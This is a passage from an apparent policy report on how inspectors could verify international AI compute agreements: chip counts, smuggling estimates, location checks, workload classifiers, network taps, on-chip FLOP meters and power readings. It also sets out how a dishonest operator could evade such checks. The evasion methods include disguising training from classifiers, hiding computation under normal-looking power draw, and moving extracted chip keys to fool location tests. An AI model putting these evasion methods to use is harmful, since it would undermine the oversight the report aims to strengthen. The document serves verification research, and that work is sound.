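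Counting chips from the wafer onward is closer to a material balance than anything inside a data center, but it brings back some measurement error. Not every die on a wafer works, and manufacturers closely guard the percentage that do. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and 85% of them work, 1,000 wafers yield 51,000 good dies. A manufacturer that reported 80% could hide 3,000 of them. It would still need memory and packaging for the hidden dies, so inspectors should count dies, memory and packaging.

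Koopmanschap and Barten expect that this kind of tracking would keep new chips inside an agreement for now. If it failed, the parties could halt production at the few plants involved. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a secret factory for advanced chips is infeasible today. Even without secrecy, adding manufacturing capacity takes years, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

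### Chinese production

The concentration is weakest in China, where Huawei designs its own AI chips, called Ascend. Memory supply is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 as Chinese factories expand, while Huawei's chips remain three to four years behind Nvidia's.

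Memory is therefore the step to watch. As long as Huawei depends on foreign memory stacks, records from three companies can help inspectors estimate the maximum number of chips it could have made. Once Chinese manufacturers supply enough stacks, inspectors can no longer estimate that maximum from those companies' records and need records from inside China.

Even a small share of the industry's output is a lot of chips. Of every 10 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia ships, 4% is 400,000, enough for about fifty simultaneous year-long runs of 10^26 FLOP each. An agreement that relied on TSMC's records but not China's would miss all of Huawei's Chinese-made chips.

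### The best open count

Koopmanschap and Barten have already attempted a global count from public information. Using Epoch AI's data, they give a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to an owning company, but had identified the facilities that house only 15%. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese buyers as a group, and the other 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for.

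But the 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not chips. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, gives the same total in H100-equivalents. The two counts can differ widely. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, worth 2 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors could not compare a list of serial numbers with a total in H100-equivalents unless they also knew the mix of chip models.

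The conversion also depends on the number format. Epoch AI compares chips by their top speed on 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in that format and about half as many on 16-bit numbers. Some chips gain more than others from the shorter format, so a declaration in H100-equivalents has to specify which format it uses.

Epoch AI has located far more of the stock since then:

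| Date | Share of global AI compute at identified sites |
|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten's figure | 15% |
| 31 March 2026 | 26% |
| September 2026 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 46% |

The September figure covers 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Much of the increase probably comes from extra research, since Epoch AI was expanding the project at the time. The latest figure has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI acknowledges a gap in its coverage of data centers below 100 megawatts.

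Epoch AI estimates the ownership figures from sales revenue because it has no serial numbers. Nvidia doesn't consistently publish sales by model, so Epoch AI also has to estimate the mix of models and their prices. In the fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from its data-center computing products. At an average of $30,000 per chip, that would be 3.4 million chips, and at $25,000 it would be 4.1 million. The difference of about 700,000 chips is far larger than most sites' entire stock.

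Bookkeeping mistakes can be as large as the amount that Koopmanschap and Barten suggest may be unaccounted for. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The ownership data also include chips from the time Nvidia delivers them to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Epoch AI points out that installation can take weeks or months more, so a chip can have an owner in the data before it reaches a data center. An official balance would need a separate account for chips in transit.

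### Smuggled chips

Export controls are a harder test of chip counting because people are trying to evade the count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had left legitimate channels, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of about 530,000. It then multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the amount each might sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

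The agreement is encouraging, but both figures depend on guesses. The first assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, a rate Epoch AI based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates give only limited support. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) put the figure for 2024 at 140,000 chips, and the newsletter ChinaTalk later started from that figure to estimate a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates are not independent.

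The Supermicro case is the largest on Epoch AI's list, at about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to the front company, but they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China.

The second largest case is a chip balance that someone actually tried to close. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000:

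136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 missing

Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP a year. The discrepancy doesn't prove smuggling, because some chips may have been in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI also allows that none may have reached China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has opaque ownership with possible Chinese ties. An inspector would have the right to ask for the 50,000 serial numbers and trace each chip, while outsiders can only calculate how many are missing.

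Customs records provide a rough equivalent of the nuclear shipper-receiver difference. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries sometimes classify goods differently, so such a gap is only a reason to investigate.

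Small purchases add up as well. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as parts of much larger contracts. It also identified 50 export shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It believes the total is almost certainly higher. Fifty-six chips hardly matter under a limit of 10,000 but are more than three times the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

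### Checking where a chip is

Some of this would be easier if chips could report their own location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. A registry records where a chip should be, but someone has to contact the chip to check that it is there between inspections.

One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away, which rules out China. Slow equipment or a busy network can make a chip look farther away than it is, so a chip that really is in Malaysia might fail the test. Nothing can make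 a chip look closer, so one in Shanghai could not pass.

A thief who extracts the chip's key can keep the key in Singapore and send the chip to Shanghai. A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond, and an owner may have good reasons to keep a sensitive cluster off the internet. The result also only places the chip within a circular area, which may be enough to enforce an export ban but can't confirm that the chip is in the hall where its owner declared it.

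Lawmakers were still working on chip tracking when the recent smuggling cases came to light. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). In May, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported advanced chips. In December, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software to estimate which country a chip is operating in. Installation is optional, so smugglers can decline it.

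### Baker's case for a reliable count

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. It argues that, with enough preparation, verifying compliance would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already handled. The Americans and Soviets even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so disclosing the locations of data centers should be possible.

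His scheme for chip accounts has at least three layers of defence, dealing separately with attempts to send chips to undeclared places, to operate them there, and to tamper with chips at known sites. By his rough calculation, inspections would directly cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation, or less. This assumes that the rules cover only compute-intensive work in data centers and that people can't use ordinary consumer chips to get around them. He also thought governments would first need secure and affordable ways to inspect a chip without exposing its user's secrets.

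Baker supports his optimism with the history of nuclear verification. The strongest systems have had no known major failures, though an undetected violation would not appear in that record. They all replaced weaker systems, including the safeguards that missed Iraq's programme. He therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI, whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will.

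Much of this still looks sound for new chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. Their main objection is that a tracking system that starts today can't follow chips already in circulation. Hidden clusters also become harder to find as the compute threshold falls. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Baker was writing when smuggling seemed limited. In late 2023, CNAS judged that the volume was still relatively low but expected larger operations to follow.

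These objections strengthen Baker's advice to start early. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, the chips sold up to now would account for only about 16% of the total computing power sold by two years from now. A registry opened today would cover the other 84% from the factory onwards, provided China's manufacturers took part.

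However, the older chips would still work. At 40% utilization, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could complete more than 80 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. China could declare them when it joined an agreement, but the serial numbers might expose the dealers who supplied them and invite demands for the chips' return. Drafters who want an honest opening inventory should probably offer an amnesty for any chip declared by a fixed date.

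## Checking what declared chips are used for

If the amnesty works and every owner declares every chip, inspectors will know how many chips there are and where they are, but not what they are used for.

An inspector can sample a cylinder of uranium months after enrichment and measure the percentage of uranium-235, whatever the operator claims. But no measurement of a chip shows whether it was used last week to train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather.

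The owner of a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents might declare that 70% of its work is serving customers, 20% is weather simulation and 10% is training small models. If that is true, training uses about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year. If every chip is instead working on one forbidden training run, training uses ten times as much, but the chip accounts still balance because no chips are missing.

Inspectors therefore need evidence about what the chips are computing. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. In general, the mechanisms that would reveal the most about the computation are the furthest from ready.

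### Provider records

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep detailed records for billing. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), these records contain the customer's identity, the type and number of chips, the hours of use, the power and network traffic of the cluster and, at some companies, how busy each chip was. They don't normally include the customer's code or data. A customer may give a false name but can hardly change the recorded chip-hours, because the provider's own systems count them. Ansari rates these records as currently deployable.

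Like a chip count, the records set only an upper limit on computation. Someone who rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days gets about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% use, and about 5 × 10^24 at full speed. This rules out a 10^25 FLOP run on those chips in that time, but not a 10^24 FLOP run.

Each provider sees only its own customers, and a company that trains models in its own buildings keeps its own records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that inspectors should assume a provider's apparently separate customers may all be working for the same actor. Under a treaty, the provider may be working with those customers too. The provider's own government can treat its records as independent evidence, but a foreign inspector has much less reason to trust them.

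### Recognising training from its physical signs

Workload classification tries to identify what a chip is doing from signs such as its temperature, memory use or electric current. This is possible because training involves steps that inference doesn't. Both include a forward pass, in which the model computes an output from an input. In training, the chip then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and updates the parameters. The update moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

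*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests having customers declare what they plan to run. Software would compare each declaration with readings of chip use, and staff would follow up doubtful cases.

The policy literature often relies on a figure of 95% accuracy for such software. The figure comes from Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, who tested how accurately software could work out which neural network a job was training. They used 3,430 jobs from an MIT supercomputer, which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, describe as AI training jobs in 26 classes of neural network. The software never had to tell training from inference, so the test didn't measure the accuracy of identifying AI training, which is how Ansari describes the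 figure. Nobody had disguised the jobs, either.

The 95% figure may overstate accuracy even for that task, because Weiss and colleagues appear to have split their data by chip, not by job, so chips from one job could be in both the training data and the test data. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that such studies mostly use jobs the researchers ran themselves, on few types of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

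Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classification against deliberate evasion. Three 2026 papers have since reported such tests: Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, and Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

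| Experiment | Readings | Hardware | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Seven of the chip's own readings | Nvidia V100s | 95% accuracy in naming the network | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine of the chip's own readings | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy in recognising training | 43–87% in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in a supply cable | One Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | 48–88% in the hardest case, at least 98% with an added rule |
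| Kimpson | Current in a supply cable | One Nvidia H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |

For five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the software to recognise them. They also tested it on each of 20 families of disguise after training it only on the others. It caught about 92% on average, but less than 90% for five of the families. An inspector should pay most attention to those five, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the disguise that works best.

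In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising training slowed it by between 28% and 69%. A run that would normally occupy 7,900 H100-equivalents for a year would then need roughly 11,000 to 26,000 to finish in the same time, which makes it harder to fit within a declared stock of chips.

Rahman and Tajdari take readings from the chip through software that the operator controls. They acknowledge that their results hold only if some hardware mechanism stops the operator from tampering with the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoid this problem by using a probe that belongs to the inspector and clamps around the chip's supply cable. But someone has to install and guard the probes, and the researchers have tried the method on only one chip.

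Kimpson comes closest to testing a declaration. The other methods learn what training looks like, while Kimpson's software learns only from recordings of the work the operator has declared and raises an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds. It didn't need examples of cheating, which helps because inspectors can't collect examples of disguises nobody has invented yet.

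The method depends on those reference recordings. When Kimpson left a type of permitted work out of them, the software usually raised constant alarms, which at least showed that something was wrong. But with some faulty recordings, it raised no alarm during the hidden training. Inspectors can test for this by running known training to see whether the alarm goes off, though this doesn't expose every fault. They would also need new recordings whenever the operator began a new type of work. Kimpson tested a model with only 168 million parameters, far smaller than the ones a treaty would cover.

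False alarms become a serious problem at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's software mistook about 3% of other work for training, so a site with 1,000 permitted jobs a day would have about 30 false alarms daily. One false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip would correspond to about 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips, though a single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate. Inspectors could wait until many chips in the same job gave the same warning, but nobody has yet shown how well that works in a large data center.

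Ansari rates classification as deployable now if the operator cooperates, and in the near term if the operator may be hiding something. The new experiments support that rating. Even a perfect classifier would show only that a chip is being used for training. To find out whether the training is a small permitted run or part of a large forbidden one, inspectors would have to add up the work across chips and over time.

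### Tapping the network and repeating the work

Inspectors can learn much more by checking samples of the actual computation. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes a way to do this without sending the operator's data out of the building:

1. An optical splitter copies all the traffic entering or leaving a group of servers, and a simple device turns the copy into hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that can identify a file of weights.
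2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the original data and a list of the work that each part of the traffic belongs to.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data center.
4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, run the declared model again on the same input and compare the outputs.

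If everything matches, the declared model produced that output. If the operator can't supply the data, it fails the check. If the outputs differ, the declaration may be false or there may have been a technical fault, so the inspectors have to investigate.

They don't need to repeat much of the work. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

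1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching an operator who has falsified 1% of the records. For the same chance of catching one who has falsified 0.1%, they need 3,000. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the data center, so a large site needs about as many checks as a small one, but 0.1% of a large site's computing is still a lot. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, it amounts to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year, which is above the threshold for the training ban that Scher and colleagues propose. To detect a tenth of that amount, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks.

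Sampling also tests only what has been recorded, so it is a better check of a declaration's correctness than of its completeness. Training that stays inside the tapped group of servers may send out very little traffic. Cankaya would therefore also compare the declared work with the servers' capacity and look for computing time or memory that the declaration doesn't explain. The draft describes this comparison as continuing research.

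Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips split long sums in ways that depend on the hardware and software. Cankaya's solution is to have the operator record the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition on a model with four billion parameters.

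A mathematical proof that the computation was correct could eventually replace rerunning it, but such proofs are still slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. An H100 could run the forward pass itself in well under a second.

Training is harder to check than inference because the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly. Inspectors can tap a group as small as a few hundred chips for inference, but for training they would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap its very fast internal links. Engineers are still testing whether simple splitters can handle those speeds. The developer could also save the weights at intervals during training, so that inspectors can rerun the training between two saved copies. Ansari says this requires research and development.

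Ansari doesn't rate network taps. Many of the parts exist. Frankfurt's stock exchange, for example, already uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its traffic. Cankaya wants a system that a data center could add to its existing chips within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the chips' cost. That seems optimistic, since nobody has yet built the whole system and tested it against attack. The draft leaves open how to install the taps securely and even how to power them.

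### Meters inside the chip

The most intrusive option is to build the check into the chip. Ansari describes three designs for counting FLOP:

- **Existing counters:** The H100 already counts operations to help engineers find faults. Using these counters would be the cheapest option and, in Ansari's view, the weakest against a determined operator, because nobody designed them to resist tampering.
- **Many small blocks:** Each block, of fewer than 40,000 transistors, would hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.
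- **A separate processor:** A second processor in a tamper-proof case would watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It would be easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

A reliable meter would give inspectors something they otherwise lack, a measured total that doesn't depend on the declarant. Suppose the meters at a site show 12 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. The owner declares 8 × 10^24 for serving customers, 2 × 10^24 for permitted training and 1 × 10^24 for weather simulation:

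12 − 8 − 2 − 1 = 1

The owner has to explain the remaining 10^24 FLOP. This is the closest AI comes to a material balance, but a meter counts all operations alike, which is like weighing uranium without measuring its enrichment. A dishonest owner could make the balance close by declaring 9 × 10^24 FLOP for customers, so inspectors would still need classification or repeated samples to test the individual entries.

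Ansari rates on-chip metering as requiring research and development, and cites a review that found no working prototypes. The survey also includes an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling threefold a year, a run that takes 7,900 H100-equivalents today would need about 19 after five and a half years and just over one after eight. The trend cannot be relied on to continue that long, but meters could easily arrive too late to enforce the threshold they are meant for.

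They don't have to be impossible to break, however. Ansari argues that they should meet the same standard as an IAEA seal, so that tampering leaves evidence. Even a government with an excellent laboratory would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time. It would have more success compromising the design or the factory, and inspecting finished chips may not reveal that.

### When inference is part of training

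All these checks become harder to interpret if a treaty bans training but allows inference, because reinforcement learning mixes the two. If a developer trains on only one in four of the tokens the model generates in its attempts, each token used for training takes about 8 FLOP per parameter to produce and 6 to learn from. More than half of the computation in this training run is therefore inference, and a classifier that labels it as inference is correct.

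An inspector also can't always tell at the time whether a computation is part of training. A company might answer a customer's question in March and train a model on the answer in June. The chips would have done the same work in March if the company had then deleted the answer. To enforce a rule against training, inspectors would have to track what the company does with the text after the chips produce it.

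Technical definitions don't remove the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that the precision of a chip's arithmetic doesn't reliably separate training from inference, because developers have also trained large models at low precision. It suggests that inspectors might detect training by watching for changes to the weights in memory, which ordinary inference doesn't cause, and expects this to be feasible within three years. That would detect the weight updates, but the chips that generate the model's attempts for training can be in a different building.

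Ansari expects training and inference to become harder to tell apart as they converge, and finds no comprehensive proposal for governing inference compute. Cankaya concludes that totals for training and inference are too coarse to expose covert development, and wants evidence that identifies every forward pass. Such evidence would reveal more, but collecting it would require much more intrusive monitoring than most governments have ever accepted.

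A drafter can avoid some of this by writing a rule that doesn't depend on the distinction. Owners could declare specific jobs, giving the model, purpose and expected FLOP for each, and inspectors could look for anything that doesn't match the declaration, as Kimpson's software does. Computation used to produce training examples would count towards the limit on the run. Companies would have to declare in advance whether they intended to train on customers' answers, and file a new entry if they changed their plans.

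### Keeping the evidence as the work happens

A nuclear inspector can often test a declaration at the end of the year, because plutonium that someone removed in March is still missing in December. But to find a forbidden training run from March, inspectors need readings or hashes recorded at the time by equipment that the owner couldn't alter.

Even a short gap in monitoring matters, because a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and no later inspection can establish whether it did. The agreement should therefore specify what happens when monitoring stops. The owner could switch the chips off until monitoring resumes, or accept that the missing hours will count as training at full speed.

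## Using electricity to check declared compute

A data center's electricity meter records its activity as it happens, because chips use energy for every operation. Utilities already read the meter for billing, so the figures exist even without a treaty. If an owner deletes the logs of a March training run, the utility's bill for that month still includes the electricity the run used.

A meter reading doesn't show what hardware a data center contains, but inspectors can check the reading itself, because a building that draws 10 megawatts of electricity must give off 10 megawatts of heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing power readings with the cooling system, the electrical equipment and the heat the site gives off.

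### Calculating plutonium from heat

Nuclear inspectors use heat in a similar way. They can't weigh the plutonium inside a running reactor, but at some research reactors they measure the heat and calculate the plutonium from it. Each splitting nucleus releases about the same energy and a few neutrons, and some of those neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium. More heat therefore means more plutonium. As a rough rule, a reactor running on natural uranium makes a gram of plutonium for each day it produces one megawatt of heat.

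At 25 megawatts, such a reactor would take about 320 days to make 8 kg, or one significant quantity. That is probably why the IAEA has long concentrated on reactors above 25 megawatts when looking for undeclared production, a practice that Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon (2016) describe in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*.

To measure the heat, the IAEA attaches its own thermometers and flow meters to the cooling system:

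heat = coolant flow × heat capacity of the coolant × rise in temperature

If 600 kg of water passes through the core each second and comes out 10°C warmer, the reactor is producing about 25 megawatts. Inspectors can then put an upper limit on the plutonium it could have made. According to the IAEA's *Verifying the Research*, inspectors also use the result to decide how often to visit.

The measurement can expose an operator who runs the reactor harder or longer than declared. Reid and colleagues point out that many research reactors have wide safety margins and can exceed their official power without much extra risk of an accident. *Nuclear Reactor Safeguards and Monitoring with Antineutrino Detectors* gives the example of a reactor that makes about 2 kg of fissile plutonium a year. A 44-megawatt reactor of similar design makes about five times as much, so an operator might secretly run the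 first at 44 megawatts. A detector 10 metres from the core could reveal this by counting antineutrinos, particles that pass through the shielding. The count would rise from 50 a day to about 220.

The IAEA has used power monitors sparingly. Reid and colleagues found that it used them at a limited number of high-power research reactors. According to *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009), the agency relied on the operator's own figures at large power reactors because the monitors were intrusive, expensive and hard to maintain, and added little to seals and cameras.

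The reactor calculation works because splitting a nucleus releases nearly the same energy in every reactor, and will still do so in twenty years. But the energy needed for one FLOP depends on the chip and how its owner runs it.

### From kilowatt-hours to FLOP

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^6 joules, so the conversion is

FLOP = kilowatt-hours × 3.6 × 10^6 × efficiency × utilization / overhead.

Efficiency is the number of FLOP the hardware performs per joule at top speed. It depends on numerical precision, because a chip can usually do more operations per joule on shorter numbers. Utilization is the average share of its top speed that the chip achieves. Overhead is the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy that reaches the computers, so a value of 1.2 means cooling and electrical losses add 20% to the computers' energy use.

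An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to Scher and colleagues. Adding 200 watts for its share of the server and 11% for overhead gives the round figure of 1 kilowatt. At 10^15 FLOP a second and 40% utilization, one kilowatt-hour then pays for

3.6 × 10^6 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs

10^26 / (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 6.9 × 10^7 kilowatt-hours,

or 69 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Spread over a year, that is a constant draw of about 8 megawatts.

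The energy estimate varies considerably with its inputs. The table shows the energy needed for the same 10^26 operations when one input changes and the others stay the same. The rows for different chips compare only chip efficiency.

| Input | Value used above | Cheaper case | Dearer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 40% | 60%: 46 GWh | 20%: 139 GWh |
| Overhead | 1.11 | 1.05: 66 GWh | 1.5: 94 GWh |
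| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit: 35 GWh | TF32, a longer format: 139 GWh |
| Chip | H100 | B200 (newer): 43 GWh | A100 (older): 125 GWh |
| All four together | 69 GWh | 14 GWh | 670 GWh |

The extremes differ by a factor of almost fifty. The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of low utilization, because a waiting chip draws less power than a working one. An inspector at a known site can also remove some of the uncertainty by identifying the installed models during the chip count and measuring the overhead with a second meter on the supply to the computers. Utilization and number format would remain uncertain, and together they still change the answer by a factor of twelve.

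### Newer chips

The B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1 kilowatt, not counting the server, according to Nvidia's specifications. That is 2.25 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10^12 for the H100 in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). A run of 10^26 FLOP on B200s would need about 43 GWh, or 4.9 megawatts for a year.

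Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement in chip energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, leading chips in 2026, four years after the H100, would need about 18 GWh for the run, or 2 megawatts for a year. This is an extrapolation, and the B200 falls somewhat short of the trend for 16-bit arithmetic.

A limit written in kilowatt-hours would therefore loosen as chips become more efficient. If chips do 40% more computation per kilowatt-hour each year, then after three years a site capped at 69 GWh a year could do 2.7 times as much computation as it can today. Better algorithms would weaken the limit further. If they also cut the FLOP needed for a dangerous model threefold a year, the energy needed would fall about 4.2-fold a year. After three years, a training run that now takes 69 GWh would take less than 1 GWh, or about 107 kilowatts drawn continuously for a year.

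### What a reading can rule out

Inspectors can get a firmer answer by asking how much computation the energy could have paid for at most. Suppose that a site full of H100s used 20 GWh last year. If every chip had run at its top 16-bit speed all the time, the site could have performed

2 × 10^7 × 3.6 × 10^18 = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which rules out a 16-bit run of 10^26. It doesn't rule out an 8-bit run, because at twice the speed the limit is 1.4 × 10^26. To be safe, inspectors have to assume the most efficient format that the chips support.

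The limit also covers everything the site did. As Ansari notes, electricity use alone doesn't show whether a site was training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate modeling or molecular simulation.

A meter that takes frequent readings can do slightly better by looking for the regular rise and fall in power use during a training run. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected training this way in simulated data with two or more readings a second, though other loads with a similar cycle also caused false alarms.

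### An operator who manages the energy

The discussion so far has assumed that the operator isn't trying to hide computation from the meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much computation a dishonest operator could hide behind a normal-looking power reading. It assumes that the meter is perfect, that the operator can't tamper with it, and that the declared work really ran.

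The trick is to do the declared work more cheaply than inspectors expect and spend the savings on something else. Suppose that a site declares 1,000 units of work and that an honest operator might use anywhere from 1 to 1.4 joules per unit. Inspectors have to accept any reading up to 1,400 joules. An operator who keeps the cost down to 1 joule has 400 joules left over, and if the hidden work costs only half a joule per unit, 800 more units fit under the limit. In general,

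hidden work = declared work × (highest cost − lowest cost) / cost of hidden work.

The operator can change how much energy each operation uses, which depends on the chip's voltage, the number format and even the values of the numbers being multiplied. An A100's top speed ranges from 19.5 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. The operator can save more energy by turning down fans or putting idle equipment to sleep. Inspectors can't subtract a standard amount for cooling, because an operator that used less than that amount could use the difference for hidden work. Time still limits the hidden work, which has to fit into whatever time the declared work leaves free.

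Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on A100s and expressed the hidden work as a share of everything the machine could do at top speed in the declared format. If their results carried over to a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, whose top speed allows about 3.15 × 10^26 operations a year, the hidden work would be:

| Case | Share of capacity | Operations a year at the example site |
|---|---|---|
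| Worst case from the power reading alone | 1.16 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| A schedule built to match the expected energy | At least 0.41 | At least 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Tightest restrictions on the operator | 0.059 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The first share is above one because hidden work can use a faster format than the declared work. It is also deliberately cautious, since it assumes the best case for a cheating operator on every input, and a real machine may not be able to reach them all at once. The second figure is harder to dismiss. If power readings were the only check, the operator of the example site could hide more than a complete run of 10^26 operations every year.

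Most of the improvement in the last row comes from information a meter doesn't supply. Inspectors would have to rerun the declared work at the clock speed and voltage they had observed to learn how much electricity it should use. Even then, the hidden amount at the example site would be nineteen times the 10^24 FLOP training limit that Scher and colleagues propose, though low-precision operations may be less useful for training than the ones they had in mind.

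### Mines, smelters and supermarkets

All of this depends on inspectors knowing which building to meter. Someone searching utility records for undeclared AI chips would look for a large load that hardly changes between day and night. Most offices and shops don't have one, but many other places do.

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI data centers, because both are buildings full of chips that run all day. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the US Energy Information Administration of 137 mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. The average site is 75 megawatts and the largest reach 500. At 1 kilowatt per chip, the combined capacity could run about 10 million H100-equivalents. Several mining companies have moved into AI hosting, and a site that did so secretly might have about the same electricity bill as before.

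Koopmanschap and Barten also list aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospitals and universities. The problem gets worse as the site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Constant load | Data centers of at least that size worldwide | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 | Crypto mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills |
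| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work |

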